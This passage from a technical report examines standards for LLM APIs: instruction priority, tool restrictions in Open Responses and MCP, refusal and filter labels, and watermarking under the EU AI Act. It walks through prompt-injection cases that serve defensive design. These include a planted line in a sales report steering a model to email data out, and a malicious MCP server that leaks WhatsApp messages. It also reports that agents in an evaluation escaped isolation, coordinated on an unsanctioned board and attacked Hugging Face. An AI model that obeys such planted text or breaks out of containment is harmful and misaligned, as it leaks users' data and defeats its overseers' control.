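The average score across 16 tests of resistance rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. The score against human attackers who adapted their approach rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent. Scores on science and mathematics tests hardly changed, but the model's replies became somewhat less appealing. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary chat questions fell from 71 to 66 per cent, and a measure of user preference fell from 0.46 to 0.40. The score for handling conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86.

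These are OpenAI's results for its own model, and they suggest that training can make role labels far more reliable with modest drawbacks. About one in eight attempts by determined humans still succeeded. That failure rate may be tolerable for a homework tutor, but it is too high for a model that can send payments after reading strangers' emails.

*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) describes another approach, in which the model is trained to reason about how the system and user instructions relate before it answers.

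Other researchers separate instructions from data more directly. StruQ, which uses structured queries, keeps the deployer's prompt apart from the data and trains the model to ignore instructions in the data. A model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it, and instructional segment embedding builds the priority of the surrounding text into those numbers. Every token of a long document then carries its priority, whereas a role marker appears only at the start.

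Both approaches require the provider to train the model to use the separation, as well as to change the API. Balp-Straffon and colleagues report that models trained this way often learn superficial shortcuts instead of a true separation of roles, and tend to refuse more requests. A model that relies on a shortcut can do perfectly on a test that resembles its training data and then fail on a document with a different layout.

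### What a standard could specify

A standard could start with a fixed set of roles and an order of authority among them. Open Responses defines neither such an order nor a label for untrusted content. A workable set of roles would be provider, deployer, user, model and tool. Naming the roles after the parties would avoid the confusion over "system". Routers would also have to preserve the roles when they translate a request for another provider.

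Zhang and colleagues argue that any small fixed set of roles is too coarse, since a group chat may have administrators, moderators and ordinary members who all send "user" messages. They propose tagging each instruction with a number, so that level 1 overrides level 5. The deployer's software would assign the number based on the instruction's source.

When they tested this with up to 12 levels, GPT-5.4 completed only about 40 per cent of the tasks correctly. This result is not comparable with the percentages in the table above, because breaking one instruction among a dozen or more made the whole task a failure. But accuracy also fell as the researchers added levels, and for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 it dropped by more than 8 per cent when only the format of the tags changed.

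For now, a standard should probably require only the few roles that providers already train on and make finer levels optional. A compulsory field with twelve levels would imply that models can distinguish between levels more precisely than they can.

A label for untrusted content would cover material that does not arrive through a tool, such as a web page pasted into a user's message. The *Model Spec* already lists "untrusted text" as a content type separate from ordinary text, although it states that some of its definitions describe features still under development. A standardised label could also record the text's source and whether a higher-ranking party has delegated authority to it.

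The standard could tie this label to a rule that the server must ensure, before building the token sequence, that nothing in untrusted text can turn into one of the special tokens that mark roles. Engineers can test this by inspecting the sequence, without running the model. The rule would prevent forged markers, but not ordinary sentences that look official. Even if the model ignores the label, the deployer's software could use it to withdraw risky tools whenever untrusted text enters the conversation.

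An instruction also has no effect if the server deletes it before the model runs. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once, and a long conversation can exceed it. The *Model Spec* says that ChatGPT shortens long conversations, keeping mainly the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know this has happened.

Open Responses has a setting called `truncation` that controls what happens when a conversation no longer fits in the model's context window, as the sales conversation might not after several weeks. If the setting is "auto", the server may drop earlier parts of the conversation, and the deployer's instruction to report figures exactly is among the earliest. The specification suggests keeping system messages but does not mention developer messages, and it does not require the server to report what it removed. If the setting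 is "disabled", the request fails with an error.

The error protects the instruction but stops the app until the deployer shortens the conversation. A standard could add a setting between the two that lets the server drop old questions and answers but requires it to keep every provider and deployer message, and to return an error if those alone do not fit. The same rule should apply when a server summarises a conversation, because the summary could keep the words of an instruction but lose the record of who gave it.

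Anyone with an API key can test the "disabled" setting by sending a request that is too long and checking for the error. The intermediate setting would be harder to check from outside, since the reply does not show what the model received. A provider could fix this by listing the identifiers of dropped messages in each reply. The deployer's software could then confirm that none of the deployer's instructions were dropped.

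## Limiting the tools a model may use

A foundation model only generates text. It cannot send an email or delete a file until another program reads a tool call in that text and carries it out. That program can block the call however the model behaves, so tool limits are among the most dependable safety rules an interface can include. They work well for controlling which tools a model can use, but much less well for controlling what it does with them.

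### From a proposed call to a result

Suppose the model in the sales example proposes a call to `send_email`. Software checks the call, for instance by comparing the tool's name with a list of permitted tools and the arguments with the tool's schema. If the call passes, a program runs the tool, which sends the email through the deployer's customer-management system. The result, such as a confirmation or an error, goes back to the model. In Open Responses, this loop can repeat many times before the user gets an answer.

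Who can stop a call depends on who runs the tool:

| Who runs the tool | Who can block the call before it runs |
|---|---|
| The deployer's own code | The provider's server, then the deployer's code |
| The provider | The provider's server |
| An outside MCP server that the provider contacts | The provider's server, then the MCP server |
| An outside MCP server that the deployer's app contacts | The provider's server, then the app, then the MCP server |

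When the provider runs a tool, the deployer can limit it only in advance, through the request. A shared rule for restricting tools therefore matters most when someone other than the deployer runs them.

### Blocking the email

A request in Open Responses has a field called `tool_choice`. The value "auto" lets the model choose whether to call a tool, "required" means it must call at least one, and "none" means it must not call any. The deployer can also name a single function that the model must call, or list the tools it may call under `allowed_tools`.

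The sales request gives the model both tools but uses such a list to permit only `get_latest_sales_report`. The specification's text describes `allowed_tools` as a separate field, but the example puts it inside `tool_choice`. A conformance test would have to resolve this ambiguity.

Suppose someone has planted an instruction in the sales report to send the figures to an outside address, and the model calls `send_email`. That name isn't in the list of allowed tools, so the provider's server must block the call. The server may treat the call as a model error, turn it into an ordinary reply, or use its own fallback, but the call never reaches the code that sends emails.

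The deployer could instead have written "Do not send any emails" in a developer message. The model would then have received an instruction that conflicted with the planted line, and McCauley and colleagues found that even a detailed warning does not make models reliable in such conflicts. The server's check only compares two names, so no wording in the report can change the outcome. Providers may also train their models to respect the list, but the specification prohibits relaxing the check on that basis.

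For "none", the specification states only that the model MUST NOT call tools and adds no duty for the server. The written guarantee is therefore weaker for a deployer who wants no tools at all than for one who permits a few, although a provider could enforce "none" just as strictly, and it would be odd not to.

The deployer writes the list of allowed tools and may leave it out, in which case the model can call everything in `tools`. The list therefore protects a careful deployer from the model's mistakes, but it does not protect the public from a malicious deployer. The specification also has no standard way to report a blocked call, so the deployer may miss signs of an attack. For example, an attempt to send an unrequested email is good evidence that someone has planted an instruction in the data.

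### A permitted tool with harmful arguments

Suppose the user reads the draft and asks the app to send it. The next request must permit `send_email`. If the report with the planted line is still in the conversation, the model may address the email to the outsider. The tool's name is permitted and the schema accepts any text as the recipient, so the call goes through.

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency's guidance on securing MCP, describes several failures of this kind. In one, an attacker manipulates a "context" argument of a mathematics tool so that it reads or writes files, although the sum and its answer look valid. In another, users of a tool for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, gave it blanket access to their accounts. A malicious or compromised tool could then copy material from private projects into public ones by reading and then writing,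 both of which were permitted.

A narrower schema can help. The deployer could replace the free-text recipient field with a choice of three approved addresses, and ordinary software could then reject any other address. A server rule can again handle that part of the problem, but it cannot handle the body of the email, where a confidential figure looks like any other number.

`allowed_tools` applies to one request at a time, so the deployer's software can also remove `send_email` once untrusted text enters the conversation. But the app then stops sending legitimate emails too, until a person approves them or starts a new conversation without the report.

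Lists of tool names also depend on each name reliably identifying a tool. The NSA reports that some systems look up tools by name in public registries as well as in local code, which has allowed attackers to substitute their own tool for a legitimate one with a similar name. MCP recommends unique tool names only within each server. Software that combines tools from several servers SHOULD distinguish them, for example with a prefix, but server names are not guaranteed to be unique either.

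### Consent in the Model Context Protocol

Open Responses covers the exchange between an app and a model, and MCP covers the one between an app and the tools. Mohiuddin's individual Internet-Draft on MCP's security describes three components. The host is the AI application, the client is the part of the host that communicates using the protocol, and the server is an outside program that carries out tool calls.

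The client first requests a list of the server's tools. In the protocol's standard example, the server returns one tool, `get_weather`, with a description and a schema that requires a location. When the model selects the tool, the client sends the server a call with the location "New York". The server returns "72°F" and "Partly cloudy", and the client passes this result to the model.

The host sits between the model's proposal and the server, so it is a natural place for the user to approve or refuse a tool call. *Tools* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification that covers these calls, specifies that a human SHOULD always be able to deny one. Applications SHOULD make clear which tools the model can use, signal when it uses one, and ask for confirmation. Clients SHOULD also show the user a tool's inputs before sending them, so that the user can notice, for example, an outsider's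 address in the recipient field.

None of this is compulsory. The protocol does not prescribe how users interact with tools, so an application that runs every call without asking the user could still conform. The written requirements for servers are stricter. Servers MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up outputs.

These four duties show that Mohiuddin goes too far in claiming that the MCP specification contains no normative, or binding, security requirements. But a phrase like "implement proper access controls" gives a tester little to check, and the NSA quotes MCP's own documentation as stating that the protocol "cannot enforce these security principles".

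Approval also becomes less reliable with repetition, because a person who has clicked "allow" forty times in a morning may not read the next request. Some developers avoid this problem by asking less often. According to a March 2026 post by Model Context Protocol (2026), developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxing, which is running a tool in a closed environment with limited access to files and networks.

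### Labels such as "read-only" and "destructive"

An application could ask for approval only when a call might do damage. To do this it needs to know what each tool does, and MCP lets servers describe their tools with four optional annotations:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing | Possible response by the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
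| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

The defaults are cautious, so a client that follows them treats an unlabelled tool as one that might destroy data and bring in text from unknown sources. Many servers provide no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

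The MCP specification requires clients to treat tool annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes the user's files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review what use a client could make of an annotation it could not trust. The designers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

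A client can partly guard against false labels by accepting any server's label that calls for more caution, but accepting labels that call for less caution only from servers it has reason to trust, such as those its own company runs. If an unknown server labels a harmless tool as destructive, the user sees an unnecessary warning, but if it labels a destructive tool as harmless, the user may lose files.

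The maintainers' post also reports that most clients treated installing a server as a sign that the user trusted it. A user who installs a server from the internet therefore implicitly accepts its descriptions of its own tools. The maintainers found no MCP client that showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest equivalent was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17 per cent of users had switched on.

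Even accurate labels describe one tool at a time, but the danger often comes from combining tools. The post cites Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. A tool that searches emails may be safe alone but dangerous when used with one that can post to a website. Researchers demonstrated this using a malicious calendar entry, an MCP server that read the calendar, and a tool that ran code on the user's machine.

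New annotations could help a client recognise such combinations. GitHub and OpenAI employees drafted one proposal for marking trust and sensitivity after finding gaps while running the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in their own products. The proposal was still listed as a draft in spring 2026, and the changes listed for the July version of MCP include no new tool annotations. The protocol's maintainers advise developers to use annotations for convenience and to rely on deterministic controls for safety.

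### Permissions that the tool's owner enforces

Authorisation is a firmer control, because the server that owns the data can refuse a call whatever the host or the model does. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth, the same family of standards that lets a person connect one website to an account on another. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The client contacts an MCP server without permission, and the server refuses and indicates where to obtain it.
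2. The client opens the user's browser at an authorisation server, where the user approves the access.
3. The authorisation server issues an access token, a string that stands for the permission.
4. The client includes this access token in every later request, and the MCP server checks it each time.

An access token can carry scopes, which are named permissions such as `files:read`. If a token has only that scope and the model proposes a call that would change a file, the server should refuse the call and name the scope it needs, `files:write`. The client can then ask the user to grant that scope, which is called step-up authorisation. Clients should request only the scopes the current task needs.

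In the sales example, the email service could issue permission to create drafts but not to send them. The planted line would then fail even if the deployer had forgotten `allowed_tools` and the provider's server had a bug. `allowed_tools` lets the deployer narrow the tools for a single request, while scopes let the user and the data owner set the outer limit.

Each access token also works for only one server. The client must name the intended server when it asks for the token, and a server must reject tokens issued for any other server. A malicious weather server that obtained a user's weather token could not use it to read the user's email.

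Authorisation in MCP is a limited safeguard because it is optional and its rules cover only tools that a client reaches over the web. A tool on the user's own computer takes its credentials from its local environment. Scopes can also be too broad, as the GitHub case shows. If a user has granted access to every project, a theft from any of them will pass the server's authorisation check.

### The NSA's guidance

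The NSA's main complaint in its guidance of 20 May 2026 is that MCP spread faster than its security model developed, so safety depends on the discipline of whoever builds each system (NSA, 2026). Many implementations omitted authentication. Those that had it often did not distinguish permission to read something from permission to change or delete it.

The NSA was also concerned that a server can often change its capabilities after a user has approved the connection, without asking again. In one demonstration, researchers connected a malicious MCP server and a legitimate WhatsApp server to the same client. The malicious server presented a harmless description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. The new description manipulated the client into exposing the user's WhatsApp messages, although nothing was wrong with the WhatsApp server's own tools.

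To prevent this, the client would have had to keep a copy of the approved description, compare each new version with it, and ask the user again if it changed. An approval prompt at installation would not have prevented it, because there was nothing suspicious to see yet.

The NSA's recommendations mostly concern the surroundings of the protocol:

- Run each tool in a sandbox, with access only to the files and networks it needs.
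- Check arguments against the intended context as well as the schema.
- Send outgoing connections through a filter that permits specific addresses.
- Treat the output of every tool as untrusted input to the next.
- Add signatures and expiry times to sensitive messages, so that nobody can alter or replay them.

It also recommends recording every call with its exact arguments. Only two of the listed measures, the signatures and expiry times, would clearly belong in the message format. The system's operator is responsible for the others, and a reader of the messages could not confirm that the operator had carried them out.

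The guidance draws on published research and public reports, and it doesn't estimate how common such attacks are. Some of its cases are demonstrations by security researchers, which prove that the weaknesses exist. That is enough to justify the precautions, but the demonstrations don't show how many users have been harmed.

### What the July 2026 version changed

The NSA wrote about the November 2025 version of MCP. A new version followed on 28 July 2026, and *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Anthropic's products would begin to support it. Most of the changes make MCP easier to run on a large scale, and several also affect safety.

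The most useful protocol change for limiting tools is a small addition to each web request. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that a client must now put the request type and the tool's name in headers, outside the message body. A company can route its employees' requests through a gateway, a program that inspects outgoing traffic. The gateway can then block `send_email` for every app in the company by reading one header, whereas before it had to parse each message body to find the tool's name.

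A server can also have selected arguments copied into headers. In the specification's example, a database tool exposes the region where a query will run, so a gateway could block queries outside Europe without reading them. A simple server rule could therefore block some harmful arguments. However, the tool's developer chooses which arguments to expose, and SHOULD NOT expose passwords or personal information. An email address is probably personal information, so the gateway would still have to open the message to check the recipient.

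Because the gateway reads the header but the tool acts on the body, an attacker could put a permitted name in the header and a forbidden name in the body if the two could differ. The July version includes an error code for mismatched headers, which gives servers a standard way to refuse such a request. Tools on the user's own computer do not use these headers, so the gateway cannot detect calls to them.

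A second change lets a server pause in the middle of a call to ask for something, such as a missing detail or the user's confirmation. The server returns a result marked `input_required`, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. In the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), the database company Supabase gives two uses: confirming the cost of a new project before creating it, and confirming a query that would delete data. The server best understands the consequences of a call, and it can now ask about them before acting. But the answer arrives as a field with the value "accept", which does not prove that a person chose it, and a developer could write software that accepts every request.

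The July version also removed sessions, the lasting connections in which a server could remember earlier requests. A server's list of tools may still change over time and differ between users with different permissions, but it MUST NOT change as a side effect of earlier requests on a connection. A server that switched tools after its second use would arguably break this rule. A malicious server would ignore the rule, and the specification does not require clients to ask for new approval when a list changes. Servers that offer notifications of changes SHOULD send them to clients that have subscribed.

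The remaining security changes tighten authorisation. Clients must now check which authorisation server sent a reply, if the reply identifies it, and must not reuse one authorisation server's credentials with another. The Agentic AI Foundation acknowledges that these measures are not fundamentally new, since OAuth systems have used them for years. They fix known weaknesses for those who implement authorisation, which remains optional. The listed changes do not include message signatures or compulsory human approval.

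### Models inside a developer's own tests

These limits apply only where someone has adopted the interface and switched them on. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which distributes open-weight models. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

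No rule in Open Responses or MCP would have applied automatically, because the evaluation was OpenAI's own and no outside deployer was sending requests that a provider had to check. Open Responses binds only those who claim to comply with it, and `allowed_tools` takes effect only when the sender includes it in a request. MCP leaves both authorisation and human approval to the implementer. OpenAI could still have chosen to apply the same controls internally.

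A list of permitted tools might have achieved little in any case. A cybersecurity test usually has to let the model run commands, and one command-line tool can scan a network, write a program or leave a message for another agent. A server that checks only the tool's name can't distinguish between these uses. The isolation of the agents failed here, and that isolation depends on sandboxes and network filters like those the NSA recommends. A rule for such cases would have to cover how developers contain their own models during tests, whatever message format they use.

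## Labelling outputs: refusals, filter results and marks of origin

When a program gets no useful answer from a model, it has to decide whether to try again, ask the user to rephrase, or alert an engineer. The right choice depends on why the answer is missing, and providers report the reasons in incompatible ways. A shared format could fix much of this, because a provider's software can detect when its own filter has intervened. A finished answer may also need a label so that people who see it later can find out that a machine produced it, and EU law now requires such marks.

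### Four outcomes that can look alike

Suppose the user of the sales app asks for the follow-up email. The provider may return a finished draft, or the model may refuse. A filter, which is a separate program that classifies requests and answers, may block the exchange even though the model produced a draft. The server may also fail.

The app can display a finished draft and retry a failed request a minute later. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns developers that retrying a refused request with the same model usually produces another refusal. A filter may block content by mistake, which the deployer can fix by changing a setting or contacting the provider.

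He (2026), a Microsoft employee, ran into this confusion and asked about it on a Microsoft support forum. Without any change to the code, a model had begun to answer even "hi" with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request". The reply reads like a refusal by the model, but He wondered whether the content filter was responsible. A label naming the source of the reply would have shown whether it was.

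Ordinary monitoring can also miss refusals. Anthropic returns a classifier's refusal with HTTP status 200, the code for success, so a dashboard that counts errors will not show it. In a batch, refused requests also appear among the successes.

If Azure's content filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The only sign is an error object in the filter results, so a deployer who checks only for blocks would mistake the unfiltered answer for one that had passed. Deployers need to know when this happens, because letting the answer through may be reasonable for an office tool but reckless for a children's app.

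### How the main providers report an intervention

OpenAI introduced its refusal label, which Open Responses also uses, with Structured Outputs, the feature that makes answers fit a deployer's schema. A schema with fields only for the steps and result of a calculation has no place for a refusal, so OpenAI put refusals in a separate field.

Other providers label outputs differently. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a stop reason with a category attached. Google has one system for its cloud platform, described in *Safety and content filters*, and another for the Gemini API, described in *Safety settings*.

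| Provider | Refusal by the model | Filter blocks the request | Filter blocks the answer | Detail about the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A `refusal` part with an explanation | An error, such as `cyber_policy` | Incomplete, with the reason `content_filter` | Scores by category, on request |
| Anthropic | Ordinary text | Status 200, stop reason `refusal` | The same | One of five categories, or null |
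| Google Cloud | No separate code listed | A `blockReason` | A finish reason, such as `SAFETY` | Probability and severity in four categories |
| Google Gemini API | No separate code listed | Error 400, such as `safety` or `jailbreak` | Error 400, `safety` | The error code |
| Microsoft Azure | No separate code listed | Error 400, `content_filter` | Finish reason `content_filter` | Severity in four categories |

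A developer who moves from one Google product to the other must look for the same event in a different place. The Gemini API uses the code `safety` for both a blocked request and a blocked answer, so developers can't tell from the code alone which was blocked.

Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about refusals by the model itself. The table in *Handle streaming refusals* lists them as ordinary text, while the billing guide for the Fable 5 model puts them under the stop reason `refusal`, like a classifier's block. An app that relied on the billing guide would treat a refusal written as ordinary text as a finished answer.

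OpenAI uses several codes for its safety errors. In the forum thread *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, a user posted the error that a flagged prompt had produced, with the type `invalid_request_error` and the code `invalid_prompt`. A program would expect that type after a formatting mistake. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* gives the code `cyber_policy` for suspected hacking, and OpenAI has another error for an end user whose identifier it has blocked.

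Some interventions don't stop the answer. When a model proposes an action on a computer screen, OpenAI can attach pending safety checks, which the developer's software can acknowledge when it returns the result. OpenAI has also sent flagged requests for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to a different model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* shows that the company added messages telling users about the switch to its command-line tool first and to its other products later.

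### A sketch of a common safety result

A shared format could put all of this into one object. The following version is only an illustration, which no provider uses:

```json
{
  "safety_result": {
    "check": "completed",
    "outcome": "blocked",
    "intervened_by": "provider_filter",
    "stage": "output",
    "hazard": "non_violent_crimes",
    "provider_code": "cyber",
    "retry": "listed_models_only",
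    "retry_models": ["example-small"]
  }
}
```

Here someone has asked the sales app for code to break into a competitor's database. The model began to answer, and the provider's filter stopped it. If the filter had been down, as can happen on Azure, the `check` field would read "not_run". The label keeps the provider's own code next to the shared hazard category, so that no information is lost in translating between the two.

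Anthropic's fallback system shows why the retry field needs more than a yes or no. When a classifier declines a request, Anthropic can run it on another of its models within the same API call, if the deployer has asked for this. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to the model's capability, so a request that is too risky for a strong model may be acceptable for a weaker one. Deployers can choose up to three fallback models from a list Anthropic permits. The reply includes the name of the model that answered and marks the handover.

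A list of permitted models would partly address the earlier concern about routers passing on refused requests, although a router could still ignore the list and send them to a competitor's model.

Engineers could test most of this object without knowing anything about the model. The provider would publish a harmless string that its filter always blocks, much like the harmless test file that antivirus software is made to detect. A tester would send the string and check that the right label comes back. This would show that the labelling works, but not that the filter catches real hazards.

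Labelling the model's own refusals is harder, because something has to recognise that a piece of text is a refusal. The line between refusals and answers is also getting less clear. OpenAI trained GPT-5 on "safe completions", which aim for the most helpful answer within safety limits, and reports that this improved both safety and helpfulness compared with training based on refusals. A model might, for example, explain in general terms why two cleaning products are dangerous together but leave out the quantities. Labelling that answer as "partial" would depend on the model reporting its own omission. A standard should probably make the filter fields compulsory and treat the label for model refusals as a best effort.

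### Agreeing on what the hazards are

The `hazard` field is useful only if providers define its categories the same way, and at present they don't. Microsoft puts harassment under "hate and fairness", whereas Google has separate categories for harassment and hate speech. OpenAI also separates harassment from threatening harassment. Microsoft has a category for self-harm, but Google's four adjustable categories don't include one.

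One of Anthropic's five refusal categories, `frontier_llm`, covers requests that could help develop competing AI models, a use its commercial terms restrict. A safety report that counted all of Anthropic's refusals would mix these commercial cases with those about malware and dangerous biology. A common format should separate commercial refusals from safety refusals.

One candidate for a shared vocabulary is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe its first full version, which grades models on their answers to prompts in twelve hazard categories:

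- Physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons (such as chemical or biological ones).
- Non-physical hazards: non-violent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, and privacy.
- Hazards that depend on context: sexual content, and specialised advice on matters such as health, law or money.

The rough matches below suggest how much translation this would involve.

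| AILuminate hazard | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | `general_harms` | Hate speech | Hate and fairness |
| Suicide and self-harm | `general_harms` | No category of its own | Self-harm |
| Indiscriminate weapons | `bio`, in part | Dangerous content | Violence |
| Non-violent crimes | `cyber`, in part | Dangerous content | No category of its own |
| Specialised advice | No category of its own | No category of its own | No category of its own |

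AILuminate has the advantage that many companies helped write it and none of them owns it. But it classifies harmful content, while some filters detect techniques. Microsoft's label "user prompt attacks" and Google's label `jailbreak` cover attempts to get around the rules, whatever the attacker wants to obtain. Such labels need a separate field. AILuminate's twelve categories are also too coarse for some purposes, since non-violent crimes can include both shoplifting and an attack on a power grid. The provider's own code would have to supply the finer distinction.

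Even when filters use the same categories, their scores may measure different things. Google's Gemini API blocks content according to the probability that it is harmful, while Microsoft's levels measure the severity of the harm. Google gives the example of "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up." The first might get a higher probability, although many people would consider the second more severe. If a router copied "high" from the Gemini API into a field designed for Azure, the label's meaning would change from "very likely harmful" to "very harmful".

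Google Cloud reports both probability and severity. In its sample of a blocked answer, dangerous content scores 0.95 for probability, rated high, and 0.43 for severity, rated medium. A shared format should have a field for each score and let providers leave either empty.

The same score from two classifiers would still not mean the same thing. Developers already struggle to interpret one provider's scores. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asked whether to allow an image that OpenAI had flagged with a score below 50 per cent. Another suggested that OpenAI publish the threshold with every result. That would help developers interpret one provider's scores, but comparing scores from several providers would require running all their filters on the same labelled examples.

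### How much to reveal, and when

Detailed reasons for filter results help honest deployers. In *Responses API with Deep Research with MCP Tool*, a developer described research runs on Azure that ended as incomplete because of the content filter. The retrieved files seemed harmless, and the developer could not find out what had triggered the filter. False alarms are common enough that Anthropic warns of them for most of its categories, including false alarms on ordinary security work and beneficial research in the life sciences.

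An abuser can use the same scores and categories. With an exact score, they can change one word at a time and watch the score fall until the request passes. A category alone helps them less, but they still learn from it which classifier to work around. Anthropic returns the category without a score, and it charges for some refusals to make large-scale probing more expensive. As of September 2026, it charged for refusals issued before any output in three categories with few false positives, including biology.

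A reasonable compromise would be to give different parties different amounts of detail. The provider would keep the exact scores in its own records, the deployer would get the stage and the category, and the end user would see a plain message. Because a malicious deployer would still get the category, a standard should let the provider return a null category for the most dangerous subjects, as Anthropic already does for refusals that fit none of its named areas.

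Streaming creates a problem of timing, because a filter may need several sentences to recognise a hazard and the user may already have read them. Providers have tried at least three approaches:

- Wait before sending. OpenAI may hold back the stream for a user it suspects while it runs more checks. If the check fails, no text appears.
- Stop partway. Anthropic can end an answer in the middle, and it directs developers to discard the partial text.
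- Send first and check afterwards. Microsoft announced an asynchronous filter that returns text immediately, for approved customers, and acknowledged the cost to real-time vetting. Microsoft guarantees its warning only within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

A thousand characters is roughly 170 words, which is enough for a short recipe or a cruel message. Discarding text also requires the app to cooperate, and doesn't help if the user has already read it. A standard could define an event that withdraws text already sent, and require apps to remove that text from the screen and the saved conversation.

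Tool calls need a stricter rule because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The app should run a call only after the provider has marked it as complete and the filter has finished. The app should also wait for OpenAI's optional moderation scores if the developer has requested them, since OpenAI advises developers to review them before showing the answer or acting on it.

### Marks that travel with the content

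A safety result stays between the provider and the app. Someone who later sees a generated picture on social media never receives the API's reply, so any sign of its origin must be in the picture itself or in a record that others can search. Three techniques exist, and they fail in different circumstances:

| Technique | What it survives | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Copying the file unchanged | Screenshots, pasted text, platforms that strip metadata |
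| Statistical watermark | Copying, and some editing | Heavy rewriting, short texts, deliberate attacks |
| Provider's own record | Loss of metadata, and some rewriting | Deleted records, content from other providers |

The main format for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The program that creates an image writes a manifest, a list of statements such as "an AI model generated this". It adds a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, and signs both with a digital certificate. If anyone changes the image or the manifest, the hash or the signature no longer matches. The signature proves who made the statements, but not that they are true.

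The manifest is easy to lose. The Washington Post (2025), in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, tested this with a video from OpenAI's Sora that carried such credentials. Of the eight platforms, only YouTube disclosed to viewers that the video was not real. Viewers can therefore infer almost nothing about a picture's origin from a missing manifest.

A statistical watermark is part of the content. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a simple method for text. Before the model picks each token, the software uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" tokens, and makes the green ones slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can count the green tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, ordinary text of T tokens should contain about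 γT of them. For a text with G green tokens, the test computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token email contains 130 green tokens instead of the expected 100. Then z is about 4.2, and a score that high would occur by chance in roughly one in 90,000 human-written texts. A 20-token message with the same proportion of green tokens has a z of only 1.3, which is weak evidence. Watermarks also work poorly where the model has little choice of words, such as when it quotes a law.

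Watermarks remain detectable after moderate editing. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people thoroughly paraphrase watermarked text. Detection then required about 800 tokens on average, at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. An essay would be long enough for this, but few emails would be.

*UnMarker* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2025) describes an attack on image watermarks that alters images without access to the detector. The attack reduced the best detection rate among the schemes tested to 43 per cent. A watermark can therefore help identify content from people who aren't trying to hide its origin, but its absence should not count as evidence that a person made the content.

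In the third technique, the provider keeps a copy or a fingerprint of each output and compares suspicious texts with this collection. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Paraphrasing Evades Detectors of AI-Generated Text, but Retrieval Is an Effective Defense*, using a database of 15 million generated texts. The method detected 80 to 97 per cent of the paraphrased texts while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of human texts. One drawback is privacy, because the provider has to store something about every answer, and some business customers pay for a service that stores nothing. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent would also be far too high for a school that checks every essay.

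### What Article 50(2) requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the outputs in a machine-readable way and make them detectable as artificial. The technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking account of cost and the type of content. The duty does not apply where a system only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied. A spelling checker is therefore exempt, but the provider of an app that writes whole sales emails probably has to mark them.

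This law is unusual in regulating the form of a model's output, but it doesn't specify a format. The European Commission left the details to a voluntary code of practice. It published drafts in December 2025 and March 2026, and the final version is due by June. Under the March draft, outputs would carry both signed metadata and a watermark, while fingerprints and logs would be optional. Combining metadata with a watermark makes sense because a screenshot removes the metadata but may leave the watermark intact, though a determined attacker can remove both.

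The duty began to apply on 2 August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a transition period for older systems as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Systems on the market before August have until 2 December 2026 to comply, two months less than the Commission had proposed.

The Act's use of "provider" matters for API standards because the term covers a firm that puts an AI system on the market under its own name, even if another company runs the model. The maker of the sales app may be such a firm. It could attach metadata to an email, but it cannot add a watermark of the kind that Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe, because the model's operator has to apply it during token selection. The maker therefore depends on the operator for a mark that the law may require the maker to provide.

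A shared format could close this gap with two fields. One, in the request, would list the marks the app needs. The other, in the reply, would list the marks the operator applied and where to find a detector for them. The app's developer could then refuse to publish unmarked outputs. Unlike most labels in an API reply, the operator's list could also be checked, because a conformance test could run the detector on a sample of long outputs.

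## Access to reasoning traces and activity logs

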